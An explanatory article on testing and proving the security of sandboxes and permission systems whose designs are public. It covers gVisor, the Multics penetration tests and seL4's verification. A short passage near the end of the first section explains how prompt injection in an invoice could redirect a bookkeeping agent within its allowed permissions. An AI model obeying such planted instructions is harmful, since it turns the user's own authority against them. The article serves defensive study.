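# Testing and Verifying Sandboxes and Permission Systems Whose Design Is Public

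## Sandboxes, permissions and attackers who know the design

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact, whatever the program tries. A permission system consists of the rules that decide which actions a user or program may take, and the code that enforces them. Browsers run the code of web pages inside sandboxes, cloud companies use them to isolate customers who share a machine, and phone operating systems require the owner's consent before an app reads the address book. Much of this code is public. Anyone, including an attacker, can read the source code of Linux or of Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome browser. An informed attacker is one who knows the design, and often the source code, but not the keys or passwords. People who rely on a sandbox therefore need to know how much review, testing or mathematical proof can establish about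 its security against informed attackers.

### One folder and one server

Suppose an office downloads a small bookkeeping program that reads invoices from one folder and sends the totals to one accounting server. The program may be malicious, or it may contain a bug that a specially prepared invoice can trigger. So the office wants one rule that lets the program read only files in the invoice folder, and another that lets it connect only to the accounting server.

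A program cannot normally reach the disk or the network card directly. It makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full control of the hardware. The kernel is therefore the place to enforce the file rule. Each time the program tries to open a file, the kernel checks the file against the rule and returns either an open file or an error. Linux has a feature for this called Landlock. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, describes how any process, even one without administrator rights, can use it to restrict its own access to files and the network. A small launcher applies the restriction to itself and then starts the bookkeeping program, which inherits the restriction and cannot lift it.

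A firewall or relay further out often enforces the network rule, forwarding traffic for the accounting server and dropping the rest. A rule that limits which outside addresses a sandboxed program may contact is called an egress rule. The *Security Model* documentation for gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, recommends setting network policy around the container, where code inside the sandbox cannot change it.

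The trusted computing base of a security property is all the parts that must work correctly for the property to hold. For the file rule, these are the kernel, the launcher, the text of the rule, the processor and the memory. The network rule adds the firewall and, if the rule gives the server's name instead of its numerical address, the lookup service that translates the name into the address. The bookkeeping program is outside the trusted computing base because neither rule depends on it. The compiler that built the kernel is also part of the base. Irvine, in *Security*, recalls Ken Thompson's account of using the compiler to plant a trapdoor in Unix that left no trace in the source code of Unix or the compiler.

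A threat model states what the defender protects, from whom, and what the attacker can know and do. Here the office protects its other files and machines from the program and from anyone who can send it an invoice. The office assumes that the sender has read the sandbox's source code. The edge of the sandbox is a security boundary, a line that the designers promise untrusted code or data cannot cross without permission.

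Even perfect enforcement does not prevent every leak. The program is allowed to read every invoice and to contact the accounting server, so it can copy every invoice to that server. If the server forwards documents to any address a client supplies, the program can use it to send the invoices to an outside address without breaking either rule. The server would then be a confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

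One way to address confused deputies is to tie authority to the request itself. A capability does this with an unforgeable token that names an object and the rights its holder has over it. If a launcher gives the bookkeeping program a token only for the invoice folder, the program has no way to request any other folder. The more common approach, a list of who may do what, lets the program name any file and relies on a check to refuse access.

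### The walls, from weaker to stronger

An office can enforce the same two rules with quite different kinds of sandbox. People usually rank sandboxes by how much of the host machine's kernel the confined program can reach. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* describes the common platforms as a spectrum, with each step moving more functions out of that kernel.

A process sandbox is the lightest kind of sandbox. The program runs as an ordinary process, and filters such as Landlock limit the files it can open and the system calls it can make. The same kernel applies the filters and handles the program's system calls, so a bug in any call the filters still allow can let the program take over the whole machine. gVisor's developers describe such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". They have a product to promote, but the description is fair. They add that filters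 work only if they are tailored to the particular program, and that a program that needs a very broad system call may be impossible to filter safely.

A container gives a program its own view of the file system, running processes and network, so it appears to have the machine to itself. All containers on a machine still share the host's kernel. *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (Amazon Science, 2020) explains that code in a container has direct access to some of the kernel's functions. Containers usually rank above process sandboxes because they hide more, but a tightly filtered process can reach less of the kernel than a general-purpose container, which has to allow most of what ordinary software needs.

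A user-space kernel, such as gVisor, stands between the program and the host's kernel. gVisor's main component, the Sentry, intercepts each system call and handles it with its own code, written in a language that rules out most memory errors. When the program requests its process number, for instance, the Sentry looks it up in its own table, and the host's kernel never receives the request. For requests that need the host, the Sentry makes its own system calls from a restricted set. To escape, an attacker has to exploit a flaw in the Sentry and another in the host's kernel, and the two kernels share no code.

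The design also splits up authority, as in the bookkeeping example. According to gVisor (2019), the Sentry could not open any files, and a separate helper process handled them. The helper had no access to the host's network, so an attacker who captured it could not send anything out. The current documentation lists configurations that relax the Sentry's limits, so an auditor has to check the settings as well as the design.

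A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel, and the processor's hardware keeps that system apart from the host. Control passes from the virtual machine to the host only at defined events, which a program called a hypervisor handles. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation and object mainly to the resources they use, since each one reserves memory and boots a full kernel. For years, cloud companies had to choose between strong isolation with high overhead and weaker isolation with little. *Firecracker*, a paper by Amazon engineers, presents a stripped-down virtual machine monitor that they built because they found neither option acceptable.

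The ranking holds for typical configurations but can fail for a particular one. A virtual machine needs software that imitates disks, network cards and other devices, and the *Security Model* points out that this software can be more complicated than a simple system call and often runs without a sandbox of its own. None of the four walls gives much protection by itself against side channels, in which one program infers another's secrets from the timing or other physical effects of shared hardware. The walls also don't protect what the owner has deliberately put inside them, so an attacker who takes over the bookkeeping program gets the invoices in all four cases.

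### Secret keys and public designs

The principle that a defence should still work when its design is public comes from military cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use by telegraph. The requirement now known as Kerckhoffs’ principle is that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another is that correspondents can change the key easily. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, generalises that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace. Claude Shannon later stated the working assumption as "the enemy knows the system". Under both maxims, designers should plan as though the design were already public, but they don't have to publish it.

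Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, applied the idea to computers and called it open design. Protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are specific and easy to guard, and never on the attacker's ignorance of the mechanism. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical customers can check it before relying on it. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

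Three more of their eight principles come up constantly in work on sandboxes:

- Least privilege means that every program and user operates with the smallest set of rights that will do the job. This limits the damage from a mistake, and it also shortens the list of programs that an auditor must read.
- Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. If a designer forgets to permit something, a user soon complains. If a designer forgets to forbid something, nobody complains, and the hole can stay there for years.
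- Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. A system that remembers an earlier "yes" to save time has to update that memory when the rights change.

Complete mediation is hard to achieve even when a sandbox checks every request. gVisor's developers describe an older kind of sandbox that inspects a system call and then lets it proceed to the host's kernel. In a multithreaded program, one thread can alter the request after the inspection and before the kernel acts on it, so the kernel can carry out a request that the sandbox did not approve.

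Secret keys also differ from secret designs in that a defender can calculate how long a key will withstand guessing. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 26<sup>4</sup>, or 456,976, possibilities. Anyone who knows how fast the attacker can guess can work out how long the password will last. No similar calculation exists for a flaw in the code, and Saltzer and Schroeder held that nobody could reliably estimate how long an attacker would take to find one. Much of a sandbox has no key at all. The hostile program is already running inside, and its confinement depends on the enforcing code being correct.

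There is still a reasonable case for keeping some details private. Saltzer and Schroeder report a common view among military specialists that a secret design makes an attack harder and, above all, more likely to be detected. An attacker who does not know which actions raise an alarm has to probe, and probing leaves traces. They also mention a proposal to build in apparent flaws and watch for anyone who tries to exploit them, which works only while attackers cannot tell the decoys from real flaws. Secrecy can also delay an attack, which helps if the defender uses the time to make repairs.

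The argument for secrecy is strongest for details that work like keys, such as alarm thresholds or the position of a decoy, because the defender can change them after a leak. It is weak for the design of the sandbox or permission system itself. If that design is secure only while it stays secret, a leak makes every site that uses it vulnerable at once. Until then, secrecy keeps out reviewers who might have found the weakness. A sensible threat model therefore assumes that attackers already know the private details, so any delay from secrecy is a bonus.

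### The reference monitor

The standard design for a trustworthy enforcement mechanism is the reference monitor, which is slightly older than Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. It was the central idea of *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel that the US Air Force had asked to work out how people with different security clearances could share one computer. A reference monitor compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program may do. The list can be drawn as a table with a row for each program or user and a column for each object. The bookkeeping program's row would have "read" under the invoice folder, "connect" under the accounting server, and blanks everywhere else.

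Anderson set three conditions. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because the monitor can't control a program that can rewrite it or its table. It must always be invoked, and if the system suspends the checks for a privileged program, that program becomes part of the security machinery and must meet the same conditions. Finally, it must be small enough to analyze and test with assurance that the analysis and tests are complete. People often shorten this last condition to "small enough to be proved correct", which is close to what Anderson intended. He wanted a proof that the model of the monitor was secure and a demonstration that the finished system matched the model.

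The report applied these conditions to a commercial system of the time, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware acted as a kind of reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. The operating system was itself a poor candidate for the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely and testers had already broken into it several times.

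A modern general-purpose kernel has millions of lines of code and fails the size condition much more badly. User-space kernels and small hypervisors are partly attempts to put less code at the boundary. The US government's catalogue of security controls still has an entry on reference monitors, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, that repeats Anderson's three conditions almost word for word. None of the catalogue's standard baselines requires this control, even for high-impact systems.

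### What each kind of check can claim

Saltzer and Schroeder called security a negative kind of requirement. A security claim is about everything a system must never do, which an ordinary test can't establish by showing that the system does what it should. Irvine gives the example of a hidden master login with a name and a password of eight characters each. There are about 10<sup>19</sup> possible names and as many passwords, so a tester working from outside would need about 10<sup>38</sup> attempts to rule the login out. She estimates that this would take a billion machines, each making ten million attempts a second, 10<sup>14</sup> years. Four methods try to do better than testing from outside, and they produce different kinds of claim.

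An audit is a systematic review of design, code or configuration against stated requirements. It produces a claim about whether a specific version conforms to those requirements, along with any departures the reviewers found. A clean result is no evidence that the system meets requirements missing from the list, and it can be wrong if the reviewers missed or misread something.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break a system's security within an agreed scope and time. A success proves that there is at least one way in. If the testers fail, Anderson wrote, the most anyone can say is that the system's security is "unknown", because so much depends on who was on the team.

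Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for misbehaviour. Each failure it finds is a concrete fact about the code. If it finds none, we can call the program safe only by assuming that in use it will never reach a state it did not reach during fuzzing. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, judge the chance that this assumption holds to be vanishingly small for any non-trivial software.

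Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that a model or program satisfies a stated property. The proof covers every case within the model, including cases nobody thought to test. The remaining doubt is mostly about the proof's assumptions, which must be true for the proof to hold and which people must check by other means.

Murray and van Oorschot give the example of row-hammer attacks, which change a memory cell by repeatedly accessing its neighbours. A typical proof about software assumes that a cell changes only when a program writes to it. Row-hammer breaks this assumption, so the machine can be vulnerable even though the proof is mathematically valid. Murray and van Oorschot suspect that outsiders take "proved secure" to mean secure against every possible attack, but the proof covers only attackers who behave as the model describes.

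An open design also changes how penetration testers work. Irvine describes a common procedure in which the team lists suspected flaws, ranks them by likelihood and seriousness, confirms them on paper or on the live system, and then asks whether each confirmed flaw points to a class of others. To make the first list, the team looks for ambiguities in the design and for mechanisms that bypass the normal controls. Published documents and source code help both hired testers and informed attackers make a longer and better list.

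Someone who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell. Coordinated disclosure means reporting it privately to those who can fix it, then publishing at an agreed time or deadline. An embargo is the period when the flaw stays private while they prepare a fix. Many flaws also receive a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

### Agents and prompt injection

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as a loop in which the model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call until it has finished the user's task. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. If an agent did the bookkeeping, a sentence in an invoice could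 redirect it, even if the code had no bugs. The file rule and the egress rule would still apply, but the attacker could use the agent to do anything they allow. Removing every instruction from what the agent reads would not work either because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, agents need some of those instructions, such as the ones in a tool's documentation.

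## Multics, 1974: what a penetration test can show

In the early 1970s the Air Force Data Services Center, in the Pentagon, wanted one computer that could serve users at every level of clearance, from unclassified to top secret. Nobody trusted the operating systems of the time to keep those users' files apart, so the military dedicated each machine to one level of secrecy. Before operators could switch a machine to another level, they had to clear every device, which was slow. Anderson's panel estimated that the extra cost might reach $100 million a year for the Air Force alone.

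Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT had developed and Honeywell sold, was the best candidate for the job. Its designers had treated security as a main goal since 1965. They put the core of the system in the innermost of eight rings of privilege, gave every file a list of who could use it, and had the processor check memory references against the current permissions. Any user of the MIT installation could read the source code, so anyone with an ordinary account there could become an informed attacker.

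The Air Force proposed a project to strengthen Multics, but Honeywell declined because it considered the system secure enough. *Thirty Years Later*, a 2002 retrospective by the two testers, Karger and Schell, says that the Air Force carried out its vulnerability analysis to show that Multics needed the work. The testers therefore had a motive to find flaws, which is a reason to be careful with their opinions. The motive matters much less for a working break-in, because Honeywell could reproduce it.

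### One flaw of each kind

Second Lieutenant Paul Karger and Major Roger Schell worked on the analysis from March 1972 to June 1973. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) reports that the work took less than half of one person's time. They therefore aimed to find just one vulnerability in each of the three areas where Multics had controls: hardware, software and operating procedures.

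They worked in four steps. They postulated a weakness in some general area, verified that Multics had it, tried an attack on the Multics machine at the Rome Air Development Center in New York State, and then used the debugged attack on the machine at MIT. Both men had once worked on Multics at MIT, but they attacked that machine from ordinary accounts, on computer time the Air Force had bought.

The rehearsal at Rome made the attack much harder to notice. An attacker who experiments on the target leaves a record of crashes and refused requests, but one who has practised elsewhere may cause only a single anomaly and then erase the record of it. Rehearsing took a second mainframe in 1974, while an attacker can now rehearse against most open-source sandboxes on a laptop.

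Karger and Schell met their goal in all three areas. One software flaw was in how the supervisor, the core of Multics, handled arguments, the values a program passes when it asks for a service. Tom Van Vleck, a Multics developer, recalls on Multicians, the developers' history site, that the faulty routine was left over from a thesis project. It no longer did anything useful, but users could still call it, and it ran with the supervisor's privileges. The team used it to make the supervisor alter its own code, and could then read any file.

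At a meeting, the penetration team handed Van Vleck his own password on a slip of paper. He had scrambled the stored passwords by squaring each one and discarding some of the bits, and the team needed only a few hundred guesses to reverse this.

On the procedural side, the two officers forged user identities and altered the dates that would have shown which files they had changed. They also planted trap doors, hidden pieces of code that give access to anyone who knows about them. They put one in MIT's development system for the next Multics machine, the Honeywell 6180, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. Karger and Schell had disarmed it, so it could do harm only if one instruction was changed. Their report contained a hint about it, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when an odd error turned up during a security audit at General Motors. Their account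 of the discovery is probably right, because they cite a page on the Multicians site that describes it, although another page there states that nobody ever discovered a back door in a 6180.

Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was not "certifiably secure" and could not safely serve cleared and uncleared users together. They accepted it for mixing Secret and Top Secret work in a benign setting with restricted access. They also judged its design significantly better than its competitors' designs, and a good base for a system that could eventually be certified. Other teams had broken into Honeywell's GCOS and IBM's OS/360 too, so Karger and Schell could not tell from the break-ins alone that Multics was better and had to study how it was built.

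### What a tiger team cannot show

A tiger team is a group of experts who try to break into a system on its owner's behalf. Karger and Schell held that such a team can find vulnerabilities but can never prove that there are none. To prove that, the team would have to cover every sequence of requests that any program could make, in every state the system could be in. Honeywell could fix every flaw the team found and still know little about the ones it missed. Karger and Schell therefore wanted the security-related code rebuilt around a reference monitor small enough to prove correct.

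Trap doors are the hardest case for a tester. Karger and Schell made one of theirs respond only to a secret key, so that nobody would set it off by accident or in routine testing. An outside team has practically no chance of finding such a trap door, for the same reason that no feasible number of guesses would uncover Irvine's hidden master login. Reading the source code might reveal it, unless the attacker has put it in the compiler. Ken Thompson took the idea for his compiler trap door from the 1974 report, though he remembered the report only as an "unknown Air Force document".

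In their retrospective, Karger and Schell called penetration testing "utterly useless" against malicious code with a secret trigger. This is correct when the testers don't know the trigger and don't read the code. But a competent team often finds ordinary programming mistakes, which many different inputs can expose.

### Secret results

Few people outside the military could learn from earlier break-ins, because the managers of the affected systems restricted the reports. Karger and Schell objected that this did nothing to stop a sophisticated attacker, who could find the flaws independently, and that it slowed the exchange of ideas needed for a proper solution. They wrote that a system with known holes is safe only if its owner controls physical access to it.

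They were more cautious in practice than this may suggest. They kept the attack programs encrypted, locked the listings in a safe approved for top secret papers, and delayed publication until Honeywell had repaired the flaws they described, which would now be called an embargo. They opposed keeping flaws secret indefinitely as a substitute for repairing them.

The US National Bureau of Standards made a different choice about what to publish in a 1976 report on operating system security. It gave vendors lists of specific flaws with early drafts, but left the lists out of the published version. It also hoped the report would stop the same flaw from recurring in one system after another. A published report can do this without the lists if it describes the class of flaw well enough for other designers to recognise it in their own code.

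Strict secrecy can also hinder repairs. Under military doctrine in 1984, a flaw was at least as secret as the data on the affected machine, and some Multics machines in the Pentagon held top secret data. When a government team tested Multics again that year, the testers were unsure whether they were allowed to tell Honeywell what to fix. One of them had no clearance and wondered whether he had just created classified information. They eventually reported the flaws.

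### A test every minute

Karger and Schell also wanted to know whether the protection hardware might fail from time to time. If a component stopped blocking forbidden requests, legitimate programs would still work and nobody might notice. They wrote a program called the subverter, which ran in the background of an ordinary session and once a minute attempted something the hardware should block, such as reading memory without permission or executing a privileged instruction. It ran for 1,100 operating hours and performed most of its tests about 3,000 times each. They saw no random failure of the security hardware.

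One of the tests ran 3,148 times without a failure. To see what that is worth, suppose that the hardware fails with the same probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

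Under the statistical rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 3,148 trials, that limit is about 0.095%.

Even for random faults, this is a modest assurance. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, a hostile program could repeat a forbidden read until it succeeded, probably within seconds or minutes. Lowering the bound to one in a million would have taken the subverter about three million clean trials of the same test, or nearly six years at one a minute. The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A broken component tends to stay broken until someone replaces it, so we may learn little more from a hundred tests in one afternoon than from one.

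The bound does not help against an attacker, because the failure rate it limits is an average over the inputs that the tester happened to use. Let *q*(*x*) be the share of trials that use input *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if that input defeats the protection and 0 if it does not. A clean run limits the sum of *q*(*x*)*f*(*x*) over all inputs. But an attacker who has read the design looks for any *x* with *f*(*x*) = 1 and uses it every time, so the attack always works, however small *q*(*x*) was. If the tester never tried that input, *q*(*x*) is zero, and any number of clean trials is compatible with a complete break.

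Multics had an input of this kind. While experimenting with the subverter, Karger and Schell found an arrangement of instructions for which the processor skipped its access check. The error was in the hardware's design, so the arrangement would work every time, and longer runs of the tests that had found no problem would not have exposed it. They also found an instruction that was missing from the manual, though it had no obvious effect on security.

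### The flaw hypothesis method

The subverter was unusual for its time. Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood (1974), in *Security Test and Evaluation Tools*, called the available techniques "quite primitive" and said they consisted mostly of reading source code by hand. The System Development Corporation, which tested its clients' computers, brought some order to this work with the flaw hypothesis method, the procedure Irvine describes of listing, ranking and confirming suspected flaws. Richard Linde published an account of the method in 1975.

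In *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues explain that a team draws its suspicions about flaws from the history of similar systems, from odd or forbidden commands, and from its own experience. The team tests a suspected flaw on the machine only if thinking it through and checking the code have not settled whether it is real. When a confirmed flaw turns out to be one instance of a wider class, the team uses that class to form new suspicions and repeats the process.

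That last step, looking for related flaws, is the main difference between Linde's method and what Karger and Schell set out to do. Their four steps ended with an attack on a second machine, which is good evidence that a flaw is real.

Hebbard and his colleagues were twelve University of Michigan students with no formal experience of penetration testing. They spent a semester trying to break into the university's operating system. Its developers had meant it to resist users who had the complete documentation and code, and the computing centre gave the students both. The students took full control of the system in several ways. Early on they found a flaw that let them write to a protected area of memory, but they did not see the area's importance at first. They later realised that it held each user's privileges and the switch for the protection system itself, so anyone who could write to it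 could control the whole system. From then on they concentrated on finding ways to write to it and ignored code that an attacker could reach only after gaining that access.

The early flaw was in how system routines checked addresses. A routine verified that every address it received lay in the user's own memory, but the list of addresses was also in the user's memory and could change between the check and the use. The students found this flaw, known as time-of-check-to-time-of-use, in several routines. The older sandboxes that gVisor's developers criticise have the same kind of flaw, because one thread can alter a request after the sandbox has inspected it.

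They also reported that they were finding flaws at an increasing rate when the semester ended. Their total therefore depended heavily on when they stopped, and estimating how many flaws remained would require further assumptions about how the search was going.

Universities still teach the method. UC Davis' *Lecture 23* (2026) uses the Michigan study as an example. UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025) teaches that the value of a penetration study comes from its documentation and conclusions, including whether flaws are endemic, rather than from whether the testers got in.

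### Multics again, ten years later

The 1984 test of Multics was part of an evaluation for a government security rating called B2, the third highest of seven. Weissman's *Security Penetration Testing Guideline* notes that B2 and the two ratings above it required penetration testing, and calls the flaw hypothesis method the best available practice. By 1984, Multics had been through the Air Force analysis, a redesign of its protection hardware and a decade of use.

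According to the *Final Evaluation Report Honeywell Multics MR11.0* (1986), the team began with about 75 suspected flaws and rated each by the probability of a successful attack and the ease of checking it. The list grew to 106, of which the team explored 84 and confirmed 70. About three quarters of the confirmed flaws were of no practical use to an attacker. All 70 were in the implementation, not the design, and most were simple programming errors.

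Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation* collects the memories of people who took part. Olin Sibert, one of the testers, knew the Multics design well and had been "highly confident" that the team would find nothing serious. On the evening after the first day of discussion, he wrote an attack that broke into the innermost ring. The team went on to find five flaws that each gave complete control of the system. Sibert estimates that the whole search took one or two person-years.

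Some of the code with these flaws was probably new, since the innermost ring had grown from about 44,000 lines to about 149,000 by the counts that Van Vleck and the evaluators give. The flaws therefore don't prove that the 1974 testers were careless, but they show how little anyone could have inferred from the earlier round of testing and repair. Van Vleck writes that the Multics developers learned from Schell that "penetrate and patch doesn't work", because the owner never knows whether an attacker has found something that the testers did not.

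### What the testing was worth

Demonstrating a flaw settles an argument about whether a system is secure enough. Honeywell had said that Multics was, but after the break-ins it added the security features the Air Force wanted and shipped them to every customer.

A test can also identify a class of flaw to remove, although removing the whole class is harder. After the Air Force team exploited the supervisor's handling of arguments, two of the system's designers proposed hardware that would check arguments automatically, and Honeywell built it into the 6180. In 1973 MIT researchers audited the supervisor for time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaws, found at least eight exploitable ones, and repaired them by making the routines copy their arguments before using them. Yet the 1984 team found many more errors of this class, most of them harmless. Sibert realised that the new hardware could not solve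 the problem by itself, because a legal value can change after the processor checks it.

Multics did better against buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the space set aside for data. Karger and Schell found essentially none in the published history of its security problems. They credit the programming language, which requires a maximum length for every string, and hardware that prevented data from being executed as code. Neither protection required an auditor to find each mistake.

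Finally, a test gives a measure of the effort a break-in takes. Hebbard and colleagues say security aims to make that effort greater than the break-in is worth to the attacker, and they regard a penetration study as a rough test of it. A test can only set an upper limit on the effort. If a small team gets in after a month, a similar team can get in with a month's work or less. But if the team fails, a luckier or better-informed attacker might still need only an evening, as Sibert did.

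In 2002 Karger and Schell complained that owners were still relying on authorised hackers to conclude that their systems were secure, and that most of those systems were weaker than Multics had been. They wanted small, verified kernels. A few of these existed and worked, but customers had not bought many. Digital cancelled a highly secure system for VAX computers because of low demand, and a project to shrink the Multics kernel produced prototypes that would have slowed the machine noticeably. Owners who could not get a verified system still had to protect the one they were running.

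Those owners have a fair case for testing. Honeywell corrected every non-trivial flaw found in the 1984 penetration test and added a separate security audit for each later change to the protected code. Gary Dixon, who ran those audits for about two years, recalls no significant problems in later releases. His recollection is weak evidence, because Honeywell cancelled Multics in 1986 and attackers had less and less reason to look for flaws. The repairs are better evidence, since they closed five ways to take over machines that held military secrets.

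Karger and Schell did not really dispute this. Karger was working in an IBM laboratory that did authorised hacking. In a footnote, the two accept that testing finds vulnerabilities to repair, but add that if a team finds nothing, the owner learns only that this team found nothing.

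## seL4: a proof of isolation and the assumptions under it

seL4 is the small, verified kernel that Karger and Schell wanted, and it runs in mass-produced electric cars. It is a microkernel, which means it contains only the functions that need full control of the hardware. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs, and seL4 isolates them from each other. According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), an overview by one of the kernel's creators, it has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while a mainstream operating system has tens of millions.

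seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, from the body that maintains the kernel, dates the completion of the first proof about its C code to July 29, 2009. Exactly five years later the developers published the code and the proof. An informed attacker can therefore read the kernel, the theorems about it and the list of things the theorems take for granted.

### From a specification to machine code

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract is the specification, which defines in formal logic what each request to the kernel does. The others are the C code and the binary, the machine code that the processor runs. The central theorem, functional correctness, is that every behaviour of the C code is one that the specification allows. Binary correctness is the theorem that every behaviour of the machine code is one that the C code allows. In terms of sets of possible behaviours:

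binary ⊆ C code ⊆ specification

The specification allows every behavior the machine code can have, so if none of the allowed behaviors breaks a rule, the machine code doesn't either. The team could therefore prove a security rule about the specification and apply it to the machine code without reasoning about the C code again. Rules about secrecy need a more careful argument because they compare two runs of the system.

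Functional correctness also rules out classes of programming error such as buffer overflows, since the specification doesn't allow them. Binary correctness removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. If a compiler inserted a Thompson-style trap door in the verified part of the kernel, the machine code would not match the C and the check would fail. The seL4 Foundation's *Known caveats in the seL4 API and implementation* lists this check only for 32-bit Arm and RISC-V processors, so users of other processors still have to trust their compiler.

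Most of the proof is in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of an argument written by people. Heiser says the first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. The 11 person-years exclude work on reusable tools, which took another nine according to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). Designing and writing the kernel had taken only two. By 2026 the proofs had grown to well over a million lines.

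Heiser also reports that the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. By that rule, a specification ten times as large would have taken about a hundred times as much effort, or 1,100 person-years. Dividing a system into modules and proving each one separately can reduce the effort, but the functions of a minimal kernel depend on each other so heavily that there are few places to divide it. The effort of proof is therefore a practical reason, in addition to the principled one, for Anderson's condition that a reference monitor must be small.

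### Two components and one channel

Suppose the office splits its bookkeeping program in two. Component A reads the invoices, and component B talks to the accounting server. They share one endpoint, seL4's term for a message channel. A holds a capability to send on it, and B holds one to receive. A program in seL4 needs a capability to refer to anything the kernel manages, and A has none for B's memory, so A cannot even request access to that memory.

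The designer's access control policy for this system is a small diagram, with an arrow marked "send" from A to the endpoint and an arrow marked "receive" from B to the endpoint. The running system is more complicated, because programs can copy capabilities, pass them on and delete them. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, describes two theorems that connect the diagram to the running system.

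Authority confinement is the theorem that the policy remains an upper limit on what components may do, however the system develops. Let *P* be the set of authorities in the policy, and let auth(*s*) be the authorities that components hold when the system is in state *s*. Then for every state *s* that the system can reach:

auth(*s*) ⊆ *P*

The policy gives B no write access to A, so B will never acquire it. If the endpoint also let A pass capabilities to B, B could gain some of A's authority, and the designer would have to include that authority in *P* from the start.

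Integrity is the theorem that a component can change only the data the policy allows it to change. If the system moves from state *s* to *s*′ while A is running, *P* must permit A to change every item of data that differs between the two states, including items the kernel changed at A's request. In the example, A can change its own data and, by sending a message, B's thread state and message buffer. It cannot change anything else, such as B's code or B's record of which server to use.

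Suppose an attacker takes over A with a malicious invoice. The attacker can then run any code inside A but can affect B only by sending it messages. Those messages can contain false totals, which B will pass on to the accounting server unless it checks them. Integrity doesn't prevent this because it limits only where A can write.

Heiser argues that capabilities also make seL4 immune to confused deputy attacks. This holds when a request comes with a capability for the object it names. But if B's designer let A's messages choose the server by name, B could still become a confused deputy, even though every theorem about the kernel would still be true.

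The theorems also depend on how the designer sets up the system. If two components have write access to each other's memory, the kernel correctly lets each overwrite the other. Even the control software of a small aircraft has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, too many to set up reliably by hand. The developers wrote a tool, CAmkES, that generates the set-up from a diagram of components and produces a proof that the set-up matches the diagram.

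### Availability, confidentiality and time

Availability means that one application cannot interfere with another's access to resources. seL4 protects the availability of memory by keeping no pool of its own that a program could exhaust. A program that wants the kernel to create an object must supply the memory from its own share. Protecting processor time requires an extension called MCS ("mixed-criticality systems"), which strictly limits how much time each program may use.

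Confidentiality means that no application learns anything about another without permission. Suppose two runs of the system differ only in application A's secrets. If the policy allows no information to flow from A to application B, B must observe the same thing in both runs. *seL4*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, proves a theorem of this kind for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. The theorem places stricter conditions on the system's set-up than the integrity theorem does. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that the guarantee holds between domains, which are groups of threads that the kernel schedules separately, and not between arbitrary pairs of threads.

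In 2026 Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the verification work, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. The proofs of functional correctness and integrity were already finished, so the announcement, *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, describes the proof of isolation as complete for that architecture, under the listed assumptions. According to an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), the work had to cover virtual processors, which were new to seL4's security proofs.

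None of these proofs covers timing. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) gives the basic example of a timing leak. Two components, A and B, take turns on a processor and share its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. When A uses some part of memory, it can push B's data out of the cache. B's next access to that data is then slower, and B can tell from the delay which part of memory A used, even though they exchanged no messages and each stayed within its own memory.

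An operating system can close some of these channels by clearing the shared parts of the processor whenever it switches between components, but only if the processor allows it. Sison (2026) reports that Qian Ge evaluated x86 and Arm hardware and found that all of it lacked instructions to clear many of these parts. Some of the features could not be switched off either, which left channels that no operating system could close. Sison and his colleagues are extending seL4's proofs to cover what they call time protection, but a proof will help only on hardware with the necessary instructions.

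### What the proofs take for granted

seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a list of assumptions short enough to review item by item:

- Assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm, handles entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to the hardware. The developers assume that it is correct and check it by careful reading.
- Boot code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel and brings it into its first consistent state. The proofs start after that.
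- The hardware must work as the formal model predicts, and seL4 has no specific protection against row-hammer attacks.
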